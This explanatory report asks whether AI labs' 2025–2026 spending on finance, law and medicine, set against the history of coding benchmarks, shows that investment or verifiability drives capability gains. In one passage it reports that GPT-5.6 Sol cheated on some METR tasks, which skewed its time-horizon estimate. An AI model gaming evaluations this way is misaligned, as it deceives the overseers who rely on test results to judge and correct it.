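# AI labs' 2025–2026 push into finance, law and medicine as a test of whether investment drives AI progress

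## How AI learned to code first, and the question that raises

Large language models are AI systems that learn from text and produce text, including computer code. In 2023 the best of them could fix almost none of the bugs that programmers report in real software. By late 2026 they can fix most such bugs, and programming has become the first profession in which people routinely give a model a whole task. Bankers, lawyers and doctors use the same models, which became good at their work later and less evenly.

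The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There are two competing explanations for why their models learned to code first. The investment explanation is that an ability improves mainly because labs put money, experts, data and computing power into it, and code got the most. The verifiability explanation is that an ability improves mainly because someone can check its results quickly, cheaply and reliably. Code is unusually easy to verify because a programmer can run it and see whether it works (the AI researcher Jason Wei has listed the conditions that make a task verifiable). If the investment explanation is right, law and medicine should follow code once the labs pay for it, whereas if the verifiability explanation is right, the same money will produce less progress in those fields until somebody finds a good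 way to score work such as legal memos.

### How a model learns to fix a bug

Labs train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, including public code. It learns grammar, facts and programming languages because they help it predict. Post-training then teaches it particular skills and conduct, such as answering a question instead of continuing with similar questions. A large part of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The scorer, called the verifier, can be a test program, an answer key, a human expert or another model.

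A bug in Django, a free toolkit for building websites, could serve as a training task of this kind. Django's rule for valid usernames used to accept names that ended in an invisible line break. The fix changed the symbol that marks the end of the permitted pattern.

1. The model receives the written bug report and the code as it stood before the repair. It sees neither the human repair nor the tests.
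2. It searches the files, edits them and hands in a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes once the bug is gone: here, a test would submit a username with a line break at the end and expect a refusal. The other group passed before and must still pass, which shows that the patch broke nothing else.
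4. If every test passes, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. The training program changes the model's internal numbers so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely. If the model made sixteen attempts and three passed, it moves towards those three.

No expert reads any of the sixteen attempts, so a lab can repeat the loop across thousands of bugs for little more than the cost of computing. Bugs are also plentiful, because GitHub, the site where programmers share code, holds years of bug reports along with the fixes and tests that resolved them. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) turned that archive into 4,723 validated reinforcement-learning tasks and released the procedure for making more.

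### From 2% to the limits of the tests

The same arrangement is used to test models. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) tested the leading models of the day on 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. The best, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software engineers had checked for fairness, and most labs adopted it. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects the scores Anthropic reported for Claude on this subset, which rose from 22.0% in October 2024 to 81.42% in February 2026.

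Labs choose their own tools when they test their own models, which muddies comparison. The testing company Vals AI gives every model the same bare command line, and the table below shows its results, with the problems sorted by how long they should take an engineer. (Three problems are longer still.)

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 problems) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | All 500 |
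|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 73% | 48% | 14% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 84% | 65% | 26% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 90% | 75% | 43% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (by September 2026) | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97.0% |

Most of the gain came on the longer problems. With the top of the ranking so crowded, Vals AI has archived its *SWE-bench Verified* page and no longer runs the test on new models.

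The last part of that climb is suspect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults, typically hidden tests that required a detail the bug report never mentioned, such as the exact name of a function. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps newer models are better at guessing what the test-writer wanted. They may also have memorized the solutions, and OpenAI found direct signs of memorization in every frontier model it probed. Given only the ID number of the Django username problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the report and the repair, down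 to the line numbers.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its public portion rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, some because the tests rejected good patches and others because they accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Even in software, then, the verifier is imprecise, though it is still good enough to train on, which requires less accuracy than ranking the best models.

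METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure of progress that depends less on public bug reports. It pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 that December at about five hours, according to a METR researcher's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

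A month later, the measurement failed for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these estimates.

Harder tests have since taken over. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in May 2026. The makers then wrote a harder version 3.0, on which the best models managed about 34%. On version 4.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 57.9% for the model of that name, released in September, and the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 56%. The most demanding of the new tests may be FrontierCode 2.0, which requires patches good enough for a real project to accept. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable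 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, both from Anthropic's own comparison.

### Four advantages at once

Besides automatic tests, software had the advantage of an immense public record, which includes open code, the arguments about it, and both accepted and rejected fixes. Labs train models on much of this material, which is how the models came to memorize the answers to SWE-bench.

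Programmers and their employers also pay for AI coding tools. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic sells Claude Code. Both supply their models to companies that build coding products. One of these companies, Cognition, sells an agent that runs on OpenAI's models. Cognition also wrote the FrontierCode test, so a paying customer now helps define what counts as good work.

Finally, the people who build the models write software for a living. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new models with helping the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The engineer who has to clean up a model's clumsy patch may sit near the people who trained the model. No lab has that kind of daily contact with tax law or cardiology unless it hires people from those fields.

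These advantages developed together and reinforced one another. Tests made training productive, the improved models sold, the sales paid for more tasks and more computing, and engineers at the labs found the remaining faults while doing their own work. The history of coding therefore fits either explanation, and the jump from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro can be credited to the budgets or to the tests. There is no comparison case in which a lab spent as heavily on code it could not test, or had the tests but did not spend. The two causes may not be separate, since a sensible company invests where training already works.

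### Why finance, law and medicine can tell the explanations apart

A better test needs fields that have attracted investment but where work is hard to check. Finance, law and medicine come close. The work is valuable, and the labs have hired bankers, lawyers and clinicians since 2025 and now say openly that they are pursuing it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra had received "targeted training for professional environments", and in the headline of *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* it promises "a new standard for professional work". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes the larger model as meant for demanding professional tasks and the smaller for everyday use. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for coding, finance and the sciences.

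Work in law, finance and medicine is often harder to check than code. Suppose a lawyer writes a memo on whether a contract clause would hold up in court. No program can test the memo, so a senior colleague has to read it. Two senior colleagues may disagree, and a court ruling comes years later or never. In finance, software can confirm that a balance sheet balances, but not that the growth forecast behind it is sensible. In medicine, a later scan may confirm or rule out a diagnosis, but it often remains unclear whether a treatment was the right choice for a particular patient.

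METR notes that its own tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear success criteria that a program can evaluate. In follow-up work, it found that AI agents perform substantially worse when the scoring includes the quality of the whole result. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks relies on trained human reviewers, a method the company calls resource-intensive.

The usual substitute for a test program is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that experts write and a person or another model uses to mark the answer. The marks can be combined in two ways. The mean-criterion score is the average share of criteria that an answer meets, and the all-pass score is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every criterion. If a model meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently of the rest, its mean-criterion score is 90% but its all-pass score is only about 35% (0.9^10).

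A better score in law does not show that spending on law worked, because the gain may be spillover, meaning that it came from general model improvement or from training aimed at another field. Spillover is also uneven. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on a coding index but about 45 points lower on a version of GDPval that rates models through head-to-head comparisons of finished work. GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task on GDPval, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so the lower rating may reflect less effort rather than less knowledge. OpenAI reported that scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 18.1% to 41.4% between the same two models.

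### What would count as coding-like gains

Here, "coding-like gains" means that three conditions hold together. One is a comparable rate of improvement. Percentages from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly, but the time a field takes to climb from about a quarter of a hard benchmark to about four-fifths is a fair yardstick. On SWE-bench Pro, that climb took eight months, though concerns about broken tasks in the benchmark apply to that figure.

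People can delegate whole tasks to a model only if it is reliable enough. SWE-bench counts a problem as solved only if every test passes, so its scores are best compared with all-pass scores in other fields, which count a task only if the answer meets every criterion. A model that meets 90% of the criteria on average in law can seem as good as one that scores 90% in code, even though a lawyer would still have to check every page of its work. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts.

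The remaining condition is that the improvement shows in real work, and coding has not yet fully met it. Models that solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified still produce a patch fit to merge less than half the time on FrontierCode 2.0. Joe Haddad, an engineer at the web company Vercel, told Anthropic that projects which had dragged on for weeks with other models were finished and approved within days, but Anthropic picked that testimonial for its own launch. Franzen suggests that engineering teams can measure for themselves how long a change takes to get through review and how often a person has to redirect the model. Banks, law firms and hospitals could measure both as well.

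## What the labs bought, built and sold in the three professions

To credit a better score in finance or law to investment, we have to know what the investment bought. A lab's push into finance might include paying bankers to write training examples, which could make the model itself better at finance. Adding menus to an existing model and selling the result as a finance product could not.

The labs' moves since 2025 supplied five things. Expert labour is the work of professionals who write tasks, produce reference answers and mark the model's attempts. Data is the profession's material, such as company accounts, case files or scans. Post-training uses that labour and data to adjust the model. A benchmark measures a model without changing it, although researchers may use the results to decide what to work on next. Product packaging is the instructions, software connections and user interface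 around a model.

Packaging doesn't change the underlying model, but it can make a product much more useful, since a model with access to the right database will answer better than one without it. The labs also use the word "data" loosely. When a finance product looks up a company's revenue in a licensed database, the model isn't trained by the lookup, and the product has to repeat it the next time someone asks. The database is training data only if the lab also trains on it.

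### Former bankers and a weekly spreadsheet

The best-documented purchase of expert labour is OpenAI's Project Mercury. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that more than 100 former investment bankers were working on it, including some from JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, along with some current MBA students from Harvard and MIT. They were paid $150 an hour. The article's sources were documents seen by Bloomberg and a person familiar with the project.

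The application process involved almost no human contact. A chatbot interviewed applicants for about 20 minutes, asking questions based on their résumés. They then took a test on financial statements and another on financial modelling, which means building a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's accounts and values the company or a deal.

Those selected were expected to submit one financial model a week. A contractor wrote a prompt in simple terms, describing a transaction such as a restructuring or a stock-market listing, and built the model in Excel. The spreadsheet had to follow the industry's conventions, down to the width of the margins and the italics on percentages. A reviewer sent back comments, the contractor fixed the problems, and the finished work went into OpenAI's systems. The contractors also had early access to the AI they were helping to build.

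A hundred people who each submit one spreadsheet model a week would need about 47 weeks to match the 4,723 tasks that *Multi-SWE-bench* drew from bugs already fixed on GitHub. Even if all hundred had worked 40 hours a week for a full year, their wages would have come to about $31 million. That is less than 0.2% of the more than $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026).

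How OpenAI used the spreadsheets is less clear. It told Bloomberg only that it works with experts "to improve and evaluate" its models and that outside suppliers recruit and pay them. The spreadsheets could serve as answer keys for reinforcement learning, or as examples for the model to imitate, a method called supervised fine-tuning. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at labs and at the startups that sell them training tasks. One said that reinforcement learning needs many attempts of differing quality, whereas imitation can work from a single good example. Imitation is therefore the practical choice for work that experts can readily produce but nobody can reliably score, which is largely true of a banker's spreadsheet.

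In July 2026 OpenAI advertised for an investment banker to join its own staff (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI is looking for a 'Subject Matter Expert in Investment Banking'*). The advert, *Subject Matter Expert, Investment Banking*, describes a different job from the contractors'. The new employee would define what good banking work looks like, build reference models and pitch books, write rubrics, and work with researchers on graders and datasets. OpenAI describes the team's output as "product requirements, evaluations, training signals, and repeatable customer solutions", so one hire would contribute expert labour, benchmarks and packaging. Candidates needed at least two years in investment banking, including live deals. The salary was $185,000 to $205,000 plus equity, which eFinancialCareers puts roughly level with what a junior banker earns.

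Anthropic also has about 40 product managers who used to be bankers, traders or other finance professionals, according to eFinancialCareers. Dianne Na, a former JPMorgan bond trader, leads them. Product managers decide what a product should do, so these hires are better evidence that Anthropic is packaging its models for finance than that it is training them for it. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has also advertised for finance experts.

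### Finance products

Anthropic was first to market, launching a version of its Claude model for financial analysts in July 2025. The product connected to databases from FactSet, PitchBook, S&P Global and others. Jonathan Pelosi, head of Anthropic's financial services business, told reporters the aim was to "turbocharge" work that analysts and fund managers already did, Banking Dive reported.

That October, Anthropic launched Claude for Excel (TechRepublic, *Anthropic Expands Claude AI for Financial Services*, 2025). The add-in puts Claude in a sidebar, where it can read a workbook, repair formulas and build new sheets, and it records each change. Anthropic first offered it to 1,000 users. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* also introduced six finance skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that Claude opens when a task needs them. One covers discounted cash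 flow models, which value a company by estimating what its future cash is worth today. Another covers the reports analysts write when they begin following a stock.

Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* followed in 2026 with ten ready-made agents, including agents for drafting pitch books, closing a company's books at the end of the month and running the identity checks banks must make on new clients. Each agent combines skills, database connections and additional Claude models that the main model can call on for narrower jobs, such as checking the method behind a valuation. A firm can adapt these parts to its own rules, and a person approves the work before it reaches a client.

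None of this required Anthropic to change the model. In both announcements, the company cited Claude's top ranking on a finance benchmark but described no training on financial work. The ranking could come from such training or from progress in coding that carried over to finance, and the announcements don't include enough information to tell which.

OpenAI responded with ChatGPT for Financial Services on 10 September 2026 and was more open about its intentions. It developed the product with the bank Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore as design partners. OpenAI explained in *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) that the bankers' worst problems were getting reliable data and producing good documents. It therefore licensed company accounts, transcripts of earnings calls and records of private companies from suppliers including Daloopa, PitchBook and Crunchbase. OpenAI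 stores this material on its own servers so that answers can cite the table or passage behind each figure.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI relies on experts to distinguish a good demonstration from usable output (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). He also said that finance was one of the industries for which OpenAI had chosen to build specific products, along with cybersecurity and software engineering, so the company was entering finance while continuing to invest in code.

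OpenAI wrote that it "will post train" its models to find, interpret and use the licensed data as the best analysts do, and that its work with the two partners would also inform post-training. This is the clearest public commitment by a lab to train on one profession's material. Unless OpenAI had already begun this training without announcing it, the plan did not affect the finance results of GPT-6 Astra, the model inside the product at launch. A fair test of the plan would compare later models' results on finance tasks with their results on tasks outside the plan.

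The licensed data may not give OpenAI much of an edge over Anthropic, because LSEG, Daloopa and PitchBook supply both companies (PYMNTS, *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift*, 2026). If OpenAI's models become better at finance than Anthropic's, OpenAI's use of the data is a likelier reason than the data itself.

### Law and medicine

In law, the move that drew the most attention was Anthropic's release of a plugin for in-house legal teams. It was one of a set published in January 2026 for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The plugin contains instructions for reviewing contracts, sorting non-disclosure agreements by risk and drafting routine replies. Anthropic released the files openly. They are mostly plain text, and Claude reads them when a job begins.

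Shares in several legal publishers fell sharply a few days later. Investors were reacting to what Claude could do with a checklist that added nothing to the model's knowledge of law. Any legal ability Claude showed came from its earlier training, some of which may have been aimed at lawyers.

Medicine offers more evidence of expert labour. OpenAI published HealthBench, a benchmark built with physicians, in May 2025. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps, and a separate version of ChatGPT for hospitals. OpenAI said at the launch that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years. That is about three judgements a day for each doctor, so a typical judgement must have been quick compared with a week's work on a spreadsheet. OpenAI also said that this feedback had shaped the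 model behind ChatGPT Health, and that it would not train its main models on users' conversations there.

Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare came out the same month. Like the company's finance products, it packages Claude with connections to outside sources, in this case official lists of diagnosis codes, US rules on what public insurance covers, and the PubMed index of medical research.

Google has been the most explicit about training. In May 2025 it released the first of its MedGemma models, which are small and which anyone can download and adapt. Google's documentation says they were trained on data including medical text, chest X-rays, photographs of skin conditions, eye images and tissue slides, with patients' identities removed from the images. For AMIE, a research system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, Google also generated practice consultations, in which the model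 talked to a simulated patient and an automated critic commented on its performance. Google therefore did aim data and post-training at medicine. But MedGemma is a specialist offshoot, and neither project shows how much medical training goes into Gemini, the general-purpose model that Google sells.

The table lists the main moves in date order. For most of the product launches, the labs disclosed no training aimed at the profession.

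| Date | Move | What it supplied | What the lab disclosed about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI publishes HealthBench | Benchmark, expert labour | A test of models, separate from their training |
| May 2025 | Google releases MedGemma | Data, post-training | Lists the types of medical images and text |
| July 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude for finance | Packaging | None |
| October 2025 | Bloomberg reports on OpenAI's Project Mercury | Expert labour | Only that experts help "improve and evaluate" models |
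| October 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude for Excel and six finance skills | Packaging | None |
| January 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health and a hospital version of ChatGPT | Packaging, expert labour | Physicians' feedback shaped the model |
| January 2026 | Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare | Packaging | None aimed at medicine |
| January 2026 | Anthropic publishes a legal plugin | Packaging | None aimed at law |
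| 2026 | Anthropic releases ten finance agents | Packaging | None |
| July 2026 | OpenAI advertises for an investment banker | Expert labour, benchmark, packaging | The team produces "training signals" |
| September 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Financial Services | Packaging, data | Plans to post-train on the licensed data |

### The firms that find the experts

The labs usually recruit these professionals through specialist suppliers, of which Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake are among the best known. These firms used to sell mainly human judgements, such as ratings of a chatbot's answers. Barber and Denain found that they now also sell complete training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks. The suppliers appeal to labs mainly because of their contacts ("they have the guys", as the founder of one environment startup put it).

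The business has grown fast. Mercor's annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million that September, according to TechCrunch figures cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). Some of the gain probably came from customers who reportedly left Scale AI, a rival, after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by October 2026.

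Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which AI products run. These figures are gross, and Mercor passes much of the money on to the experts. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

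In June 2025 Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that demand for experts had also shifted, from academics to working doctors, lawyers and bankers, who can judge a model on the tasks their jobs involve (TBPN Digest, *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody*, 2025). Foody's company sells those experts' work, so his claim is partly a sales pitch, but it fits with Project Mercury, which came to light four months later.

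Pay figures are less complete. ForkLog reports that about 20% of contractors at Labelbox, another supplier that works with OpenAI, earn more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn more than $120. Project Mercury's $150 an hour would put a banker in the top tenth among Labelbox contractors. ForkLog expected rates for the best experts to reach $150 to $250 within eighteen months.

Hiring experts seems easier than supervising them. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that managing them and checking their work limits growth. A researcher at a smaller lab worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do their work. In a legal memo or a valuation, another expert has to catch that, which adds to the cost.

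### How the spending compares with coding

No lab publishes what it spends on finance, law, medicine or code, and Mercor's totals combine all four. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the trade in training data, notes the lack of good statistics but credits most recent progress to small datasets made by experts in fields such as programming and finance.

Even the totals are uncertain. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, ForkLog reports. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a different forecast of $500 million for training data in a single year, with spending falling after that. The two may count different things, since a simulated copy of an office program may not count as "training data". Both figures were reported secondhand. If the $1 billion is right,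 it was about 5% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025.

The nearest figure for Anthropic is for planned spending. The Information reported in September 2025, in an article cited by Barber and Denain, that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. The report does not divide the money by field either.

Prices for single items are better documented. Barber and Denain's sources mostly put a training task at $200 to $2,000. A Project Mercury spreadsheet that took ten hours would cost $1,500, within that range. Mechanize, a startup that builds such tasks, estimates that the computing needed to train on one costs about $2,400, so the expert's fee may not be the larger part of the cost. Simulated websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments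 and RL for Science*, which suggests a total of between $4 million and $20 million.

The limited evidence on the mix of fields suggests that training tasks still favour code. The current wave of reinforcement learning began with OpenAI's o1 model, which the company trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain found that tasks in those two fields remain the most plentiful, and that the rare task that costs $20,000 tends to involve complicated software engineering. Office work is now one of the main areas of growth, but it includes filing expense reports and updating customer records as well as banking, so the share that goes to finance, law and medicine must be smaller than the category as a whole.

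The labs also started work on the professions later than on code. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and Project Mercury became public about a year after that. Comparisons of progress in finance and code at the end of 2026 should allow for code's head start and for finance's budget, which was probably smaller by an unknown amount.

The labs' choice of office tasks complicates the comparison further. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office tasks meet both conditions. For example, a model using a simulated Bloomberg terminal might have to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and a program can check its answers against the correct ones. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* describes labs paying startups for copies of Excel and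 Salesforce in which models can practise. Some of the money spent on finance therefore goes to the parts of it most like code, and if those parts improve fastest, the result will fit both explanations.

### The records that firms keep to themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have had trouble buying the data they need to develop models that outperform people in particular fields. They need more of it from companies in finance, biotech and energy, many of which are wary of handing it over, according to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* (December 2026). A large American financial firm, a utility and a maker of business software had each refused a request for data, according to PYMNTS's summary of the reporting, *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). The companies fear that they would be helping to train a future competitor.

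This reluctance had been building for months. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reported that large firms, including Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, had demanded new guarantees from the labs or cut back their use of the models. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing over "zero data retention", a promise to keep no copy of what a customer sends. Some customers wanted firmer control, and *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) found more of them turning to open models, which a company can run on its own computers.

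The same industries do buy the labs' products. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude and that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through it. But heavy use does not automatically give the labs training data. OpenAI, for example, does not train on its finance customers' business data by default.

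Those files would be valuable because they hold more than the labs can license. A database from PitchBook or LSEG holds published facts about companies, while a bank's own records hold years of lending decisions and whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. Labs could use those outcomes to check a kind of judgement that is otherwise hard to mark. The refusals therefore matter to both explanations, because they limit what investment can buy, and what it cannot buy is partly a means of checking the work. Software had less of this problem because so much of its record was already public.

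For now, the labs hire people who know from experience how the work is done. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (2025) reports that most of Mercor's contractors used to work at law firms, investment banks and other secretive businesses, and that some still have day jobs and submit material on the side. Foody said that Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from their former workplaces, but acknowledged it was possible that "there are things that happen".

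## The case that investment decides which abilities improve

If the investment explanation is right, the labs' purchases of experts and data matter more than anything peculiar to banking, law or medicine. The argument has four steps:

1. A lab cannot train a model on every kind of work, so its staff choose which tasks to include.
2. They choose mainly by expected revenue and company strategy.
3. The model improves a lot at the chosen tasks and much less at the rest.
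4. A field where models are weak is therefore usually one the labs have not yet worked on, and it will improve when they do.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, argued much of this case in April 2026 at a conference run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. He wanted to explain why the same model could reorganize 100,000 lines of code and then advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, when he needed to bring his car to wash it. In his published transcript, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he attributes the pattern to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". The second factor is the investment explanation, and Karpathy thinks that many easily checked tasks never got into training because they were not worth enough money.

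In a post on X about the talk, Karpathy said more bluntly that "revenue/TAM dictates what the frontier labs choose to package" into reinforcement learning. (TAM, the total addressable market, is all the sales a product could possibly win.) Earlier that month, he had written that fields such as coding are so valuable to business customers that "the biggest fraction of the team is focused on improving them". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced that post on his blog. Karpathy was working outside the labs at the time, and announced the next month that he was joining Anthropic (*I’ve joined Anthropic*, 2026). His account of the labs' priorities is an informed inference, without budget figures to support it.

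In Latent Space's podcast interview *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), Ashvin Nair gives a reason to believe the third step. Nair worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before moving to Cursor, which makes coding tools. When he joined OpenAI in 2022, he would have taken a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, as proof that AI was solved. OpenAI's models reached that standard, but most programming jobs still needed programmers. Nair argues that reinforcement learning can, with fairly little effort, make a model the best in the world at the tasks it practises, but that this ability carries over poorly to other tasks. He says the labs therefore have to "bring the world of economically useful tasks in distribution", meaning into the set of tasks they train on.

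The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also attributes gains in benchmark scores to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and worked answers that target the abilities being tested. Millidge's evidence is the amount spent. Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from big labs. This spending shows that the labs expected the data to be useful, but it doesn't show what effect the data had on the models.

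### The chess games in GPT-4

Karpathy's favourite example is chess. He says GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 because of a large amount of chess data that "someone at OpenAI decided to add", though many people took the improvement for a by-product of general progress.

OpenAI researchers had confirmed part of this in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. GPT-4's pre-training data included records of chess games, all between players with Elo ratings of at least 1800, the level of a strong club player. The researchers did not give the number of games or measure how much they helped.

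Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the chess games in GPT-4's training had a large effect. Willison (2024) observed that, as of November 2024, no other company's models had shown any talent for chess, and thought the games explained the difference. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-4 trained without the games. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may also have been smaller than it looked. In September 2023 users discovered that a version of GPT-3.5 without chat training could play at a rating of roughly 1800, so the older model had seemed weak partly because of its chat training or the way people asked it to play.

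Later chess results may be better evidence than the GPT-4 story. Few skills are easier to check than chess, because free programs such as Stockfish can score any move in moments. A lab that wanted a strong chess player could use the same training loop that taught its models to fix bugs. Yet in late 2025, models that excelled at mathematics and code were still poor at chess. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, and it rated OpenAI's o3, on its low setting, at 758. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

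Models looked better on puzzles. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) used a program to generate 100 new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40% of them. Five experienced human players each tried 20 of the positions and scored between 40% and 75%. Epoch AI says chess has little broader significance, which is probably also why no lab has made a serious effort at it.

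Two small experiments in the same research show the effect of targeted training. The *ChessArena* team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chess, and it performed nearly as well as reasoning models many times its size, though those models play chess poorly. When the OpenAI researchers trained models only on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on the average puzzle but not on hard ones.

A perfect verifier is not enough, because somebody has to decide to use it. The chess example is therefore good evidence against the idea that checkability alone produces ability. It is much weaker evidence about law or medicine, because OpenAI already had a reliable measure of quality in chess. It could select games by players rated above 1800 only because every game has a result that feeds into a rating. Lawyers have no comparable rating that would let a lab keep only the best lawyers' memos.

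Karpathy extends the argument to qualities that are hard to check. He complains that models write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organized, and that they could not simplify a small teaching program however often he asked. He suspects that their training includes no reward for elegance, or a poor one. He sees no fundamental obstacle: "The labs just haven't done it yet." This is the most ambitious version of the investment explanation, and chess cannot support it. Supporting it would require a case in which labs spent heavily on work that is hard to score and the models improved anyway.

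### Excel, browsers and slides, one skill at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) draws a pessimistic conclusion about the labs' models from the labs' spending. A supply chain of companies sells environments in which models practise tasks such as web browsing or financial modelling in Excel, while a person starting a new job does not have to rehearse every program in advance. Patel argues that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, this preparation would soon be pointless, and if they are not, AI that can replace human workers is further off than many of its builders believe.

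Patel infers from the labs' choice of skills that they expect their models to go on generalizing badly, and are therefore building in whatever skills they hope to sell. Some people defend the practice as a step towards an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how machines can learn efficiently, but an AI researcher does not need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

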